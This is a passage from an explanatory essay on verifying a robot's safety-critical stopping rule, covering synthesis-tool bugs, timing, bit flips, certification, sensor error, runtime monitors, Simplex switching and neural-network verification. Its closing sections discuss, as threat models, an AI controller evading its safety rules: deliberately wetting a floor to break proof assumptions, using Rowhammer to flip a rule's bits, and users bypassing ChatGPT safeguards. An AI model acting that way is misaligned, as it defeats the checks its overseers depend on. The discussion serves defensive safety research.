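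Ordinary C compilers now do much better in this simple kind of random testing. Vericert avoids the problem with a proof. Herklotz and colleagues mention Catapult C, a commercial tool designed to output a circuit only if it can prove the circuit equivalent to the program.

#### How far equivalence checking helps

If a checker covers every possible input and finds no difference between the circuit description and the netlist, the netlist is correct for that design, even if the synthesis tool has bugs. This is translation validation applied to hardware, and it means engineers have to trust the checker instead of the synthesis tool.

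Equivalence checkers can also have bugs. *Who checks the checkers?*, by Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues, reports 16 bugs in three commercial tools that compare C-like programs with Verilog. Nine of the bugs made a tool declare two different designs equivalent. In one case, the checker accepted a circuit that outputs −1 as equivalent to a program whose result was 1. These tools work one level above synthesis, so the results don't measure the checkers that compare Verilog with netlists. Herklotz and Wickerson point out that when Yosys both synthesises a design and prepares it for one of those checkers, it can misread the Verilog in the same way both times, and the comparison then succeeds despite the error.

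The fixed-point stopping rule is small enough to check by simulating every case. Its speed has 11 bits, its distance 14 and its memory one, which makes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, cases. A simulator that tries a million cases a second needs just over a minute. A processor like Silver has far too many possible states to test this way. The simulator may also have bugs, and *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) warns that such bugs can let a design pass simulation and then fail as a chip. To reduce this risk, an engineer could run the test in two unrelated simulators.

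### Placement, routing and the bitstream

Placement and routing tools also optimise the circuit's logic, and they do this after most verification is over. In *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026) generated 57,316 random netlists, ran them through Vivado 2024.2 and compared the logic before and after. About 3.3% of the netlists failed the comparison.

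Cosgrove and colleagues isolated two bugs behind these failures. In one, Vivado changed an input of a lookup table from a constant 1 to 0. That can be harmless if the tool changes the table to match, but this table was being rewritten while the circuit ran, so the change altered the output. AMD, which makes Vivado, confirmed the bug and fixed it in a later version. The other bug connected an output directly to an input instead of to an adder, and AMD had not confirmed it when the paper appeared.

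Some of the random netlists differ from anything a synthesis tool would produce, so ordinary users may never encounter these bugs. But the method can also miss bugs, because a solver proved only about 6% of the netlists unchanged. Most of the rest passed because a simulation with 100,000 random inputs found no difference.

The comparison also leaves out the routing. If the tool sent two signals through the same switch on the chip, the netlist would still look right. The bitstream is even harder to check, because outsiders can't easily interpret it. NASA's handbook recommends simulating the design with the delays of the finished layout, but these simulations are slow and cover only the inputs an engineer thinks of.

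Cosgrove and colleagues suggest that developers could write a placement and routing tool in a proof assistant and prove it correct. That would once have taken years of specialist work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that the AI models of late 2025 brought a sudden, large advance in formal proof, and expects that projects of this size may soon become routine. A proof would still need an accurate description of the chip's switches and configuration bits, which manufacturers often keep secret.

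An engineer can test the stopping rule by loading the bitstream into the FPGA and trying all 67 million cases. Each case takes two clock ticks, one to set the memory bit and one to read the result, so at a million ticks a second the test takes a little over two minutes. The test checks synthesis, placement, routing and the bitstream together, as long as the chip stores nothing except the memory bit and behaves later as it did during the test.

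### When signals arrive late

A register stores whatever is on its input wire when the clock ticks. The netlist is accurate only if the wire has settled by then. In the stopping rule, a new speed has to pass through a multiplier, several adders and a comparison before it reaches the register `last`. If this takes 12 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 10, the register may store a half-finished result.

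A timing analyser adds up the worst-case delays along every path and lists the paths that are too slow. It doesn't need test inputs, so it can't miss a rare case. But it relies on the manufacturer's delay figures and the clock speed the engineer enters. A chip may be slower than the analysis assumes if it gets hotter than the figures allow for or its battery voltage drops too low.

A robot's circuit can run slowly enough to leave a generous timing margin. At a million clock ticks a second, each signal has 1,000 nanoseconds to settle, and the circuit still gets 100,000 ticks in every tenth of a second. A slow clock doesn't prevent the opposite fault, in which a new signal arrives so early that it disturbs the value the register is still storing, so the analyser has to check for that separately.

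#### Inputs that change at the wrong moment

Timing analysis also assumes that signals change in step with the circuit's clock. A laser scanner has its own clock, so its output can change just as a register reads it. The register's output may then stay between 0 and 1 for a while, a condition called metastability, and two parts of the circuit may read it as different values.

The usual defence is a synchroniser, which consists of two registers in a row. If the first becomes undecided, it has nearly a full clock tick to settle before the second reads it. In the standard model, the average time between failures is

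e^(t/τ) / (w·f·g)

where t is the time allowed for settling, τ describes how quickly the register settles, w is the length of the dangerous moment around each tick, f is the clock frequency and g is how often the input changes. Suppose τ is 0.05 nanoseconds, w is 0.1 nanoseconds, the clock runs at 100 MHz and the input changes 1,000 times a second. With one nanosecond to settle, the circuit fails about every year and a half. With two, it fails about once in 750 million years. The failure never becomes impossible, but extra time makes it extremely rare.

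When each wire has its own synchroniser, the bits of a number can arrive in different clock cycles. In the stopping rule's units, a distance of 1 metre is 1,024, or 10000000000 in binary. When the obstacle gets one unit closer, the number becomes 01111111111, and all eleven bits change. A circuit that reads the new lower bits and the old top bit gets 2,047, which is almost 2 metres. A robot at 1.8 metres per second needs about 1.09 metres to stop and should brake, but this reading would let it accelerate. If the circuit samples the scanner only ten times a second, it uses the wrong distance for a tenth of a second. The scanner therefore has to signal when the whole number is ready, and the circuit must wait for that signal before reading it.

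### Bit flips

A charged particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory. FPGAs are especially sensitive because many store the circuit itself in memory. Under the stopping rule, the robot brakes if the obstacle is too close or if the robot is already braking and still moving. This "or" could be a lookup table with the entries 0, 1, 1 and 1. If a particle changes the entry for "too close but not yet braking" to 0, the robot never starts to brake.

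A common defence is triple modular redundancy, which uses three copies of a circuit and a voter that follows the majority. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

For a p of 1%, this is about 0.03%. The formula leaves out voter failures and doesn't apply to synthesis bugs, since all three copies of the circuit would produce the same wrong output.

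Podivinsky, Lojda and colleagues measured how bit flips affect a robot controller in *Evaluation Platform for Testing Fault Tolerance Properties* (2018). The controller ran on a real FPGA and steered a simulated robot through a maze. In each run, the team flipped either a single bit in the lookup tables or one bit every 15 seconds until the controller failed or the robot reached the goal. They tested a dedicated circuit and a small processor, with about 5,000 runs for each combination of controller type and fault pattern.

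| Controller | Failed after one flip | Failed under repeated flips | Collisions under repeated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated circuit | 3.96% | 29.12% | 11 |
| Dedicated circuit, three copies | 0.04% | 3.22% | 0 |
| Processor | 5.42% | 44.02% | 55 |
| Processor, three copies | 0.06% | 8.14% | 7 |

The processor did worse in every comparison, which Podivinsky and colleagues attribute to its greater complexity. This is another reason to use a dedicated circuit for a short rule. Three copies helped much less under repeated flips because the damage built up until two copies were wrong. Reloading the FPGA's configuration can repair such damage, but the team left that for later work.

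In most failed runs the robot stopped, but this robot moved one cell at a time and waited for each new command. A robot that keeps rolling when its controller stops sending commands would have hit more walls. The experiment also flipped only bits in lookup tables, whereas a particle can hit the bits that set the wiring.

### Tampering

An attacker who knows about a translation bug can use it to hide a backdoor. In *Lost in Translation*, Solt and Razavi (2025) describe designs that look harmless and pass verification in the HDL, but that a buggy tool turns into a different circuit. Their summary of the paper lists 20 translation bugs and 25 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *SynFuzz* (2025) describes an attack through a malicious cell library, the collection of gates from which a synthesis tool builds a netlist. A proof about the HDL doesn't detect either attack,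 but comparing the finished netlist with the HDL can detect both if the checker interprets the HDL correctly and has trustworthy definitions of the gates.

A factory could also alter the chip after all these checks. Inspectors can open a chip and compare photographs of its layers with the layout, but a full inspection destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. If one chip in a hundred has been altered and the inspectors open 50, they have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

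Testing every input doesn't rule out tampering either. An altered stopping-rule chip could contain a hidden counter, give the right answer in all 67 million cases and still stop braking after a month. An FPGA makes such an attack harder to plan because the factory doesn't know which circuit the buyer will load, but the buyer then has to protect the bitstream.

### The CLEARSY Safety Platform

Railway engineers already build safety systems without trusting every tool. The CLEARSY Safety Platform, the board that Ribeiro and colleagues chose for their drone monitor, combines a proof about the program with runtime checks. *The CLEARSY safety platform* (Lecomte, Déharbe and colleagues, 2020) explains how the proof and the checks work together.

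The developer writes a specification and a program in the language B. A prover then shows, mostly without help, that the program meets the specification and never divides by zero, overflows or reads outside a table. Two toolchains, neither of which has been proved correct, translate the program into machine code. One uses CLEARSY's own compiler and goes through assembly language, and the other goes through C and GCC.

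As in the drone monitor, both processors run both translations, and the board switches off its outputs if there is any difference. Each processor compares the variables of its two translations in every cycle. The processors compare results with each other at least every 50 milliseconds, and over many cycles they also compare the stored programs. The board also checks that the outputs are physically in the state the program commanded.

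The electronics follow the same principle. An output needs both processors, one to supply the energy and the other to supply the command. On boards for real installations, a processor must keep generating an alternating signal to keep an output on. The signal passes through a transformer, which blocks steady current, so neither a frozen processor nor a short circuit can keep the output powered. On a robot, such an output could hold the brakes open.

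A robot's designer would have to allow for the 50 milliseconds, in which a robot at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres. The larger board available in 2020 also had only 20 on-off inputs, and the fixed-point stopping rule needs 25 for its speed and distance. Using units of 1/128 instead of 1/1024 would reduce that to 19, but would round distances to steps of nearly 8 millimetres. The two processors must also read the same values, so the board shuts down if the distance changes between their readings.

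#### What the cross-checks miss

The safety argument depends on two independently developed tools not making the same mistake at the same moment, and Lecomte and colleagues treat the chance that they will as negligible. Tests of synthesis tools give some reason for doubt, since Vivado, Quartus and Yosys all had bugs in how they extend numbers to more bits. The bugs were not identical, but they suggest that separate teams make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a language. CLEARSY reduces this danger by keeping its language small and using only unsigned numbers for safety variables.

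All four running copies also come from the same B program, so if its specification has the wrong braking rate, all four give the same wrong answer. The code that coordinates the processors can contain mistakes too. One version had a fault in how the two processors synchronised their clocks. Short sessions didn't reveal it, but it was discovered during a course when people left the boards running over long coffee breaks.

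#### Where it runs

By 2020, railway projects in Brazil, Sweden and the United States used the platform's building blocks, and two certification bodies had issued three certificates. CLEARSY first developed its compiler to control metro platform doors in Brazil. The platform cost several million euros to develop, and CLEARSY estimates that it cuts software development and certification costs by at least 30%, but says it doesn't yet have complete figures. The company's best experts built the first applications, and Lecomte and colleagues write that the real test will come when ordinary engineers use the platform.

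### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety electronics, and the railway standard EN 50128 grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 4 is the strictest and applies where a failure could kill people. Lecomte and colleagues report that both standards highly recommend formal methods at the top levels. The standards give many other techniques the same rating, so a developer can usually choose an approved combination without formal methods. EN 50128, for example, accepts modelling in place of formal methods in one of its combinations for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

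Assessors therefore accept a proof as evidence, but only as part of a larger case. For CLEARSY's platform, a complete proof of the B program is one of the conditions for using the existing safety case of about 120 pages. The rest of the case covers the electronics, the development process and the checks during operation. A developer may depart from the recommended techniques by showing that the design is safe, but an assessor who is personally responsible for a mistake has little reason to agree to something unusual.

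Certification rules for tools vary. In the railway case, the assessors certified the whole product, so CLEARSY didn't need a certificate for each compiler. FPGA vendors often have their tools certified instead. Vivado is certified under IEC 61508 and the car standard ISO 26262. Cosgrove and colleagues, who found the placement and routing bugs in it, note that certification doesn't rule out all bugs. IEC 61508 also recommends measures for the circuits at each design step, including simulation, timing analysis and netlist checks.

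Certification requirements can break a chain of proof. CLEARSY's first controller for platform doors ran on a Siemens device whose certification required developers to enter programs in Siemens's own editor. The team proved its program in B and translated it, but then had to type the result in by hand. People had to review the typed version after every change, which cancelled most of the benefit of the proof.

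ISO 13849 grades the safety functions of machinery by performance level and sorts control systems into categories by how they respond to faults. In Category 3, which is common for industrial robots, no single fault may disable the safety function. A single chip does not meet this requirement, even if its stopping rule is proved correct, because a broken wire could block its brake signal. The maker would need a second channel, or brakes that engage whenever the signal disappears, together with a way to detect faults before they accumulate.

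## Sensors, surroundings and learned controllers

A robot with a flawless chip can still drive into a wall if the chip gets the wrong numbers. The proof of the stopping rule is about d, the true distance to the obstacle, and v, the robot's true speed, but the robot has only a reading from a laser scanner and a count from a wheel sensor. Using these measurements in place of d and v requires justification.

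### Errors with a known limit

This is easiest when the sensor's error has a limit. Suppose the speed reading v̂ is wrong by at most 0.05 metres per second and the distance reading d̂ by at most 0.03 metres. Let f(v) be the distance that the stopping rule requires at speed v. For the robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, accelerates at up to 1 and decides every 0.1 seconds,

f(v) = 0.25v² + 0.15v + 0.0075

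The robot has to assume that it is moving as fast, and that the obstacle is as close, as the readings allow. It may therefore accelerate only if

d̂ − 0.03 > f(v̂ + 0.05)

The true distance is at least d̂ − 0.03. The true speed is at most v̂ + 0.05, and f grows with speed, so f(v̂ + 0.05) is at least f(v). The test therefore implies the original rule, d > f(v), so the original proof applies. At a measured speed of 1 metre per second, the measured distance must exceed about 0.471 metres instead of 0.4075.

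Mitsch and colleagues proved in dL that such margins work among moving obstacles, with separate theorems for errors in position, errors in speed, and brakes weaker than the controller assumes. In the worst case for the third theorem, the robot accelerates on a dry floor and then has to brake on a slippery one.

Their theorem about speed errors still assumes that the controller can detect exactly when the robot has stopped. They argue that a robot should be able to detect this even with inexact speed readings. That is reasonable while the wheels grip the floor, but a wheel sensor also reads zero when the wheels lock and the robot slides.

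Cautious assumptions cost distance. For a robot with a measured speed of 1 metre per second, the formulas give these values:

| Assumption | Distance required before accelerating |
|---|---|
| Exact readings, full brakes, stationary obstacle | 0.41 m |
| Readings off by up to 0.05 m/s and 0.03 m | 0.47 m |
| The same errors, and brakes at half strength | 0.80 m |
| Exact readings, full brakes, obstacle approaching at up to 1.5 m/s | 1.38 m |

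The limits have to hold for every reading. Mitsch and colleagues mention that engineers can instead take a limit from a probability distribution, such as two standard deviations, and that the guarantee then becomes a probability. Errors may exceed such a limit often. If a scanner's errors are independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of its readings overestimate the distance by more than two standard deviations, which at ten readings a second is about one every four seconds.

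### Questions without an error limit

Another rule might require the robot to stay below 0.3 metres per second within 2 metres of a person. The robot can measure the distance, but it needs something like a neural network to decide whether the object in its camera image is a person. That answer is either right or wrong, and a margin like the 0.03 metres can't make a wrong answer safe. A score of 0.97 from the network doesn't mean that it is right 97% of the time, especially in a building unlike those in its training images.

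Engineers can measure how often the network fails, but they need many tests, and the result applies only to situations like those tested. If the network recognises the person in all of 3,000 independent test pictures, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 people in similar pictures. If none of the pictures included people in costumes, engineers can't use this result to estimate how often the network misses such people.

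A rule that doesn't depend on recognition is often better. The robot could treat every object as a person, which is safe but makes it move slowly past shelves. The stopping rule already needs no recognition, since it applies to any obstacle.

Even then, the scanner has to detect the obstacle. Laser light can pass through a glass door, so the scanner may measure the distance to the wall behind it, an error of several metres. An engineer can use a language such as RoboWorld to record the assumption that all obstacles reflect the laser, but somebody still has to check the building for glass.

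### The same program on two robots

The motors can also differ from what the rules assume. In *A systems re-engineering case study*, Slipper ran the same high-level program on a LEGO Mindstorms controller in occam and on an FPGA in Handel-C. Both languages share CSP's model of communicating processes. Each robot had to follow a path around a desk and recognise the desk's edge with a light sensor.

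The LEGO robot's path served as the reference. The FPGA robot turned through different angles and followed the wrong path, although the two programs had the same structure and sent the same speed commands.

Slipper then told both robots to turn a motor by 1,000 counts of its rotation sensor. At full speed, the LEGO robot's count reached 1,790 on average and the FPGA robot's reached 1,238. At 80% speed, the averages were 1,415 and 1,208. The motor voltages differed, probably because of their drive circuits. Slipper tested only a mode in which the motors coast to a stop instead of braking.

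A verified compiler would not have prevented this, since it preserves the commands but not their effect on the wheels. An engineer who moves the stopping rule to new hardware therefore has to measure the braking rate again, even if the code is identical.

### A joint proof for a paint robot

Engineers can include the hardware in the proof if they have a good model of it. Murray, Sirevåg and colleagues did this for an ABB paint robot in *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* (2021). The robot charges paint particles to roughly 40 to 90 kilovolts so that an earthed car body attracts them. The air may contain flammable solvent, so a voltage that differs from the operator's setting could start a fire.

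An earlier version of the control software did not always follow the setting properly. ABB had missed this despite certified quality procedures that included static analysis, unit tests, component tests and two rounds of system tests, the second with real paint.

A proof about the software alone can show that the software sends the right command to the power electronics, but not that the voltage follows that command. Murray and colleagues therefore modelled the software in RoboChart and the electronics in Simulink, a common engineering simulation tool. They based the Simulink model on laboratory tests of ABB robots. FDR checks the software, and Simulink's own verifier checks the hardware. The team combines the results using a mapping that connects the software's inputs and outputs to the sensors and electronics.

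The main property is that the voltage settles close to a new setting within ten seconds. The proof relies on the fact that operators never change the setting more than once every ten seconds. The method revealed the errors in ABB's old software. Once these were gone, Murray and colleagues could show that the voltage follows the setting and that the software switches the voltage off when the power supply is unstable.

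The result holds for electronics that behave like the Simulink model. If a capacitor wears out and the voltage falls more slowly than in the model, the proof no longer applies to the robot. The system needs a way to detect this while the robot is working.

### Checking the model while the robot runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a check from the dL model used in the safety proof. A ModelPlex monitor tests whether the model allows the change from one reading to the next. If not, the monitor starts a fallback action, such as braking. The tests in VeriPhy's sandbox are of this kind.

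One part of the monitor checks the controller. For the stopping rule, a new acceleration a must satisfy

a = −b, or (v = 0 and a = 0), or (d > f(v) and −b ≤ a ≤ A)

These are the three options in the dL program, from which KeYmaera X derives the conditions automatically.

Another part of the monitor checks whether the robot moves as the physical model predicts. If the robot brakes from 1 metre per second at 2 metres per second squared, it should be moving at 0.8 metres per second after a tenth of a second. A reading of 0.9 suggests the brakes have only half their assumed strength. In practice the monitor needs some tolerance, or ordinary sensor errors would trigger it constantly.

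Even if the monitor works perfectly, it may detect the problem too late. Suppose the robot is coasting at 1 metre per second and starts to brake 0.31 metres from a wall, which the stopping rule permits. The floor is wet, so the brakes work at half strength. When the monitor detects this a tenth of a second later, the robot is 0.215 metres from the wall and needs 0.405 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second.

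Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit, which the designer can allow for with a larger margin. Without such a limit, the monitor still detects a deviation at the next reading, but the fallback can only reduce the harm.

### Switching to a controller with a proof

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules. It is usually a neural network, and far too complicated to prove safe as a whole. In the Simplex architecture, a robot can use such a controller for most of its work and switch to a simpler controller that has been proved safe when there is danger.

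*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a DSL for building robots this way. The programmer supplies the two controllers, the time Δ between checks and the conditions for switching. The compiler generates the code that switches between the controllers.

The programmer first needs a set of states, Safe, in which the proved controller can keep the robot indefinitely. For the stopping rule, Safe can be the set of states that satisfy d ≥ v²/(2b), the invariant from the dL proof.

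Let Reach(s, t) be all the states that the robot could get into within time t from state s, whatever commands it receives. At every check, the switching code applies two rules:

- If the learned controller is in charge and Reach(s, 2Δ) is not entirely inside Safe, switch to the proved controller.
- If the proved controller is in charge and s is in a smaller set, Safer, switch back.

A robot that starts in any state in Safer stays inside Safe for at least 2Δ, whatever commands it receives, so the learned controller can't cause an accident immediately after it regains control.

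#### Why the switch has to look two steps ahead

Suppose Δ is 0.1 seconds and the code looked only one Δ ahead. With the robot moving at 1 metre per second, the code would leave the learned controller in charge at any distance above 0.4075 metres from a wall. The robot is 0.41 metres away, so it passes the check, and the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can.

At the next check, the robot is 0.305 metres from the wall, moving at 1.1 metres per second, and needs 0.3025 metres to stop. The code switches to the proved controller while the robot can still stop, but that controller runs on its own schedule and may not send a command for another 0.1 seconds. If the robot keeps accelerating until then, it will be 0.19 metres from the wall, moving at 1.2 metres per second, and will need 0.36 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 0.8 metres per second.

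Looking 2Δ ahead raises the required distance to 0.58 metres. The code then switches at the first check, when the robot is 0.41 metres away. Even if the proved controller starts 0.1 seconds later, the robot has 0.305 metres left and needs 0.3025. MARVeLus used two ticks in its stopping distance for a similar reason.

The safety proof assumes that each controller runs at least once every Δ and that the proved controller never leaves Safe. Its only assumption about the learned controller is the range of commands it can send. The code must therefore allow for the worst command in that range, even if the learned controller would never send it.

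#### 104 hours of simulated flight

Desai and colleagues tested the method on a drone that patrols a city. They protected the flight controller, the route planner and the battery management separately. The battery module makes the drone land while it still has enough charge to descend from its maximum height, even if the battery drains as fast as possible before the switch to landing takes effect.

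On a route between four points, the fast flight controller took 10 seconds on average but could collide with obstacles. The proved controller alone took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14.

In 104 hours of simulation, the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres. The proved controllers prevented a possible failure 109 times, and the unproved ones were active more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the code had switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the proved controller in time. This broke the assumption about Δ, so the theorem did not apply.

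Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent these crashes. A dedicated circuit for the switch and the braking command would also remove the cause. Neither change would address the experiment's simplifications. All obstacles were stationary and known in advance, there was no wind, and the drone had reliable estimates of its position and speed. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to several robots at once, also in simulation.

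### One rule for a nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a separate safety system to a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store. The ordinary navigation software plans the route. The safety system's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

The rule runs as a small program in Gwendolen, a language for agents that act on explicit beliefs. If the nearest laser reading is below 5 centimetres, the program adds the belief `too_close`, then sends a stop signal and adds the belief `stopped`. While the signal is on, a separate program between the navigation software and the motors replaces every velocity command with zero.

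A model checker proved

G (believes too_close → F believes stopped)

In words, whenever the agent believes that it is too close, it eventually believes that it has stopped. This is much weaker than the rule, because it replaces "immediately" with "eventually", as the model checker can't express time limits. The formula also describes only the agent's beliefs, and the agent adds the belief `stopped` after sending the signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. A robot with broken brakes would therefore satisfy the formula even if it hit a barrel.

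The 5 centimetres are enough only if the robot's speed is also limited. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds, it can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 0.29 metres per second.

Benjumea and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program that passes commands to the motors gives stop signals priority. The proof covers a model of the program's logic, not the Python version that runs on the robot. In a simulated store, the safety system stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the route planner. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time the team moved cones and barrels into its way.

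The safety system has two acknowledged limitations. It shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software it supervises, so one failure could disable both. Stopping is also not always safe, for example if the robot stops next to a hazard.

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids the gap between the Dafny model and the Python program. Its monitor for robots that work beside people is written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the proofs are about the same definitions that run. The monitor classifies each situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency and picks the mildest action allowed at that level. The proofs show, among other things, that the monitor never lets the robot continue in an unsafe situation.

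"Unsafe" here depends on the numbers the monitor receives and the thresholds the user chooses. Rashid's proof does not cover the sensors. The stopping distance is also a setting that does not change with speed, so the user has to set it for the robot's top speed. In the stopping example, where the top speed is 2 metres per second, it would be about 1.31 metres even when the robot is moving slowly.

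### Proving properties of a neural network

Engineers can also try to prove that the learned controller itself is safe. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents Vehicle, a language for stating what a neural network must do.

Their example is a car in a crosswind. The car's sideways position p must stay between −3 and 3. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A neural network c receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car stays on the road if the network satisfies

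|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25

To see why, write e and e′ for the errors in the previous and current readings and g for the next change in the wind. The equations of motion give the car's next position as

p = [c(x, y) + 2x − y] + e − 2e′ + g

The bracket is less than 1.25 in size, e is at most 0.25, 2e′ at most 0.5 and g at most 1. These bounds add up to 3, so the car stays on the road and the next reading is again between −3.25 and 3.25. A network that always output y − 2x would make the bracket zero. The condition lets a trained network differ from this ideal by any amount less than 1.25.

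The proof has two parts that need different tools. A proof assistant can handle the argument about the car but not the neural network, which has too many numbers and no meaningful parts to reason about. Specialised verifiers such as Marabou can search for inputs that make a network break a condition, but they have no model of the car. They also work with the network's own inputs, which in this example are scaled so that −3.25 becomes 0.09375 and 3.25 becomes 0.90625.

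The programmer writes the condition once, in the car's units, and Vehicle translates it for each tool, scaling it for Marabou and keeping the original units for the proof assistant Agda. Vehicle can also turn the condition into a measure of how badly a network violates it, which developers can use in training. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the verified network, so Agda rejects the proof about the car if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

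#### Where Vehicle stops

The verifiers that Vehicle relies on accept only linear conditions, but the stopping rule contains v². An engineer could replace the curve 0.25v² with straight lines that lie on or above it. With four lines between 0 and 2 metres per second, the required distance grows by at most 1.6 centimetres. More complicated physics is harder to approximate this way.

Daggitt and colleagues also list floating-point arithmetic and quantised networks as open problems. Quantised networks store their numbers with few bits, so they suit small chips. A proof that assumes exact numbers may not hold for the rounded network the robot runs, just as the stopping rule can fail when a circuit rounds in the wrong direction.

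Vehicle also does not solve the problem of recognising people. The car's condition can be written because x and y are positions. A condition for a camera would have to define, in terms of pixels, which images contain a person, and nobody knows how to write that definition. Engineers can require that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer, but a network that consistently mistakes a person for an object can also meet this requirement.

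### Filters for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models make the problem harder. They are large neural networks that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into a robot's movements. Several projects in 2026 leave the model unchanged and filter its commands with control barrier functions.

A control barrier function h is positive or zero when the robot is safe, and could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter allows a command only if

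rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the robot gets to the obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. If h is the distance d and α(h) is h per second, a robot 0.4 metres from a wall may drive towards it at no more than 0.4 metres per second. Such a filter typically replaces a forbidden command with the closest permitted one, so it interferes less than SOTER's switch. A robot that can't change its speed instantly needs an h that includes the braking distance, such as d − v²/(2b).

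Many parts of a robot arm could hit something, and so could an object it is carrying. *WBAG* (2026) describes a filter that covers the arm's links and adds the held object to the protected shape after the robot grasps it. The filter corrects the model's commands without retraining it. *VLPSA* (2026) also aims to protect the robot's full body.

Other filters prevent more than collisions. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions earlier work that enforces "semantic" constraints, which depend on what objects are. For example, such a constraint could forbid holding a full cup over a laptop. These filters also depend on recognition, so a wrong label can make them permit a movement they should prevent.

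Collision filters can have a similar weakness. The filter in *WBAG* reconstructs the shape of its surroundings from camera images. If the reconstruction misses a thin cable or a glass vase, the mathematical guarantee against collisions doesn't cover it. A separate monitor with its own distance or force sensors could stop the arm in some of these cases, as long as its sensors don't miss the same objects.

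## What the approach offers AI safety

Besides faulty rules, circuits and sensors, AI safety researchers worry about an AI system that is cleverer than its designers and finds ways around their rules. Tegmark and Omohundro think mathematical proof can control even such a system. However intelligent it is, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, and a small program can quickly check a proof that took enormous effort to find. People could then use the work of an AI system they don't trust, as long as it supplies a proof that the work meets their specification.

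A chip between a neural network and a robot's motors can block every command that breaks the stopping rule, however intelligent the network is. But a more intelligent network could be better at finding situations in which the theorem's assumptions are false. For example, a cleaning robot that controls its own water supply could wet the floor and halve its braking rate. To cover this case, the rule would have to assume a wet floor from the start, so the robot would have to keep a greater distance.

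Some gaps are in the hardware, far below the level at which people write rules. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro describes Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. If a learned controller shared a memory chip with the stopping rule, it could in principle change the rule this way. Putting the rule in a separate circuit with its own registers prevents this attack.

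### Machines that check before they act

Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that tests an action against a formal specification before allowing it. They would put this hardware in robots, drones, DNA synthesisers, chip factories and the processors that run AI. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. If terrorists tried to use AI to design and release a virus, the contracts could stop the synthesiser from making it and the drones from spreading it.

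The hardware might check a digital signature, or a proof attached to a program. For the stopping rule, engineers prove the theorem once, and the chip then tests one inequality for each command, ten times a second.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs. They expect these programs to run in place of the networks. One reason is that it is hard to calculate limits on what a large network can do. Omohundro illustrates the difficulty with x − x. If x lies between 0 and 1, a simple method that treats the two copies of x as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Over the billions of operations in a large network, such errors can grow until the limits are useless. Better methods track how the values are related, but they take more computing time.

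Giving up neural networks could greatly reduce performance. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but argues that using them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. It may be possible to combine learned and verified components in a robot, since SOTER's simulated drone kept its learned controller and lost only part of its speed when a proved backup was added.

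### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. The dL proof of the stopping rule is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is that the robot must be at rest whenever it touches an obstacle, and its verifier is KeYmaera X.

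The evidence can be a proof that harm never happens, a proved limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite the history of bridges, where about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

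They accept that tests can support a numerical claim. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, they say, it probably fails less than once per million miles. "Probably" is weak here, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing this test. The result also stops applying if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes deploying the AI system alongside a monitor like ModelPlex's and a trusted backup controller. Permission to operate can also expire, so a robot could work for an hour and then have to park until the verifier approves the next hour.

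### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, first led by David Dalrymple. ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

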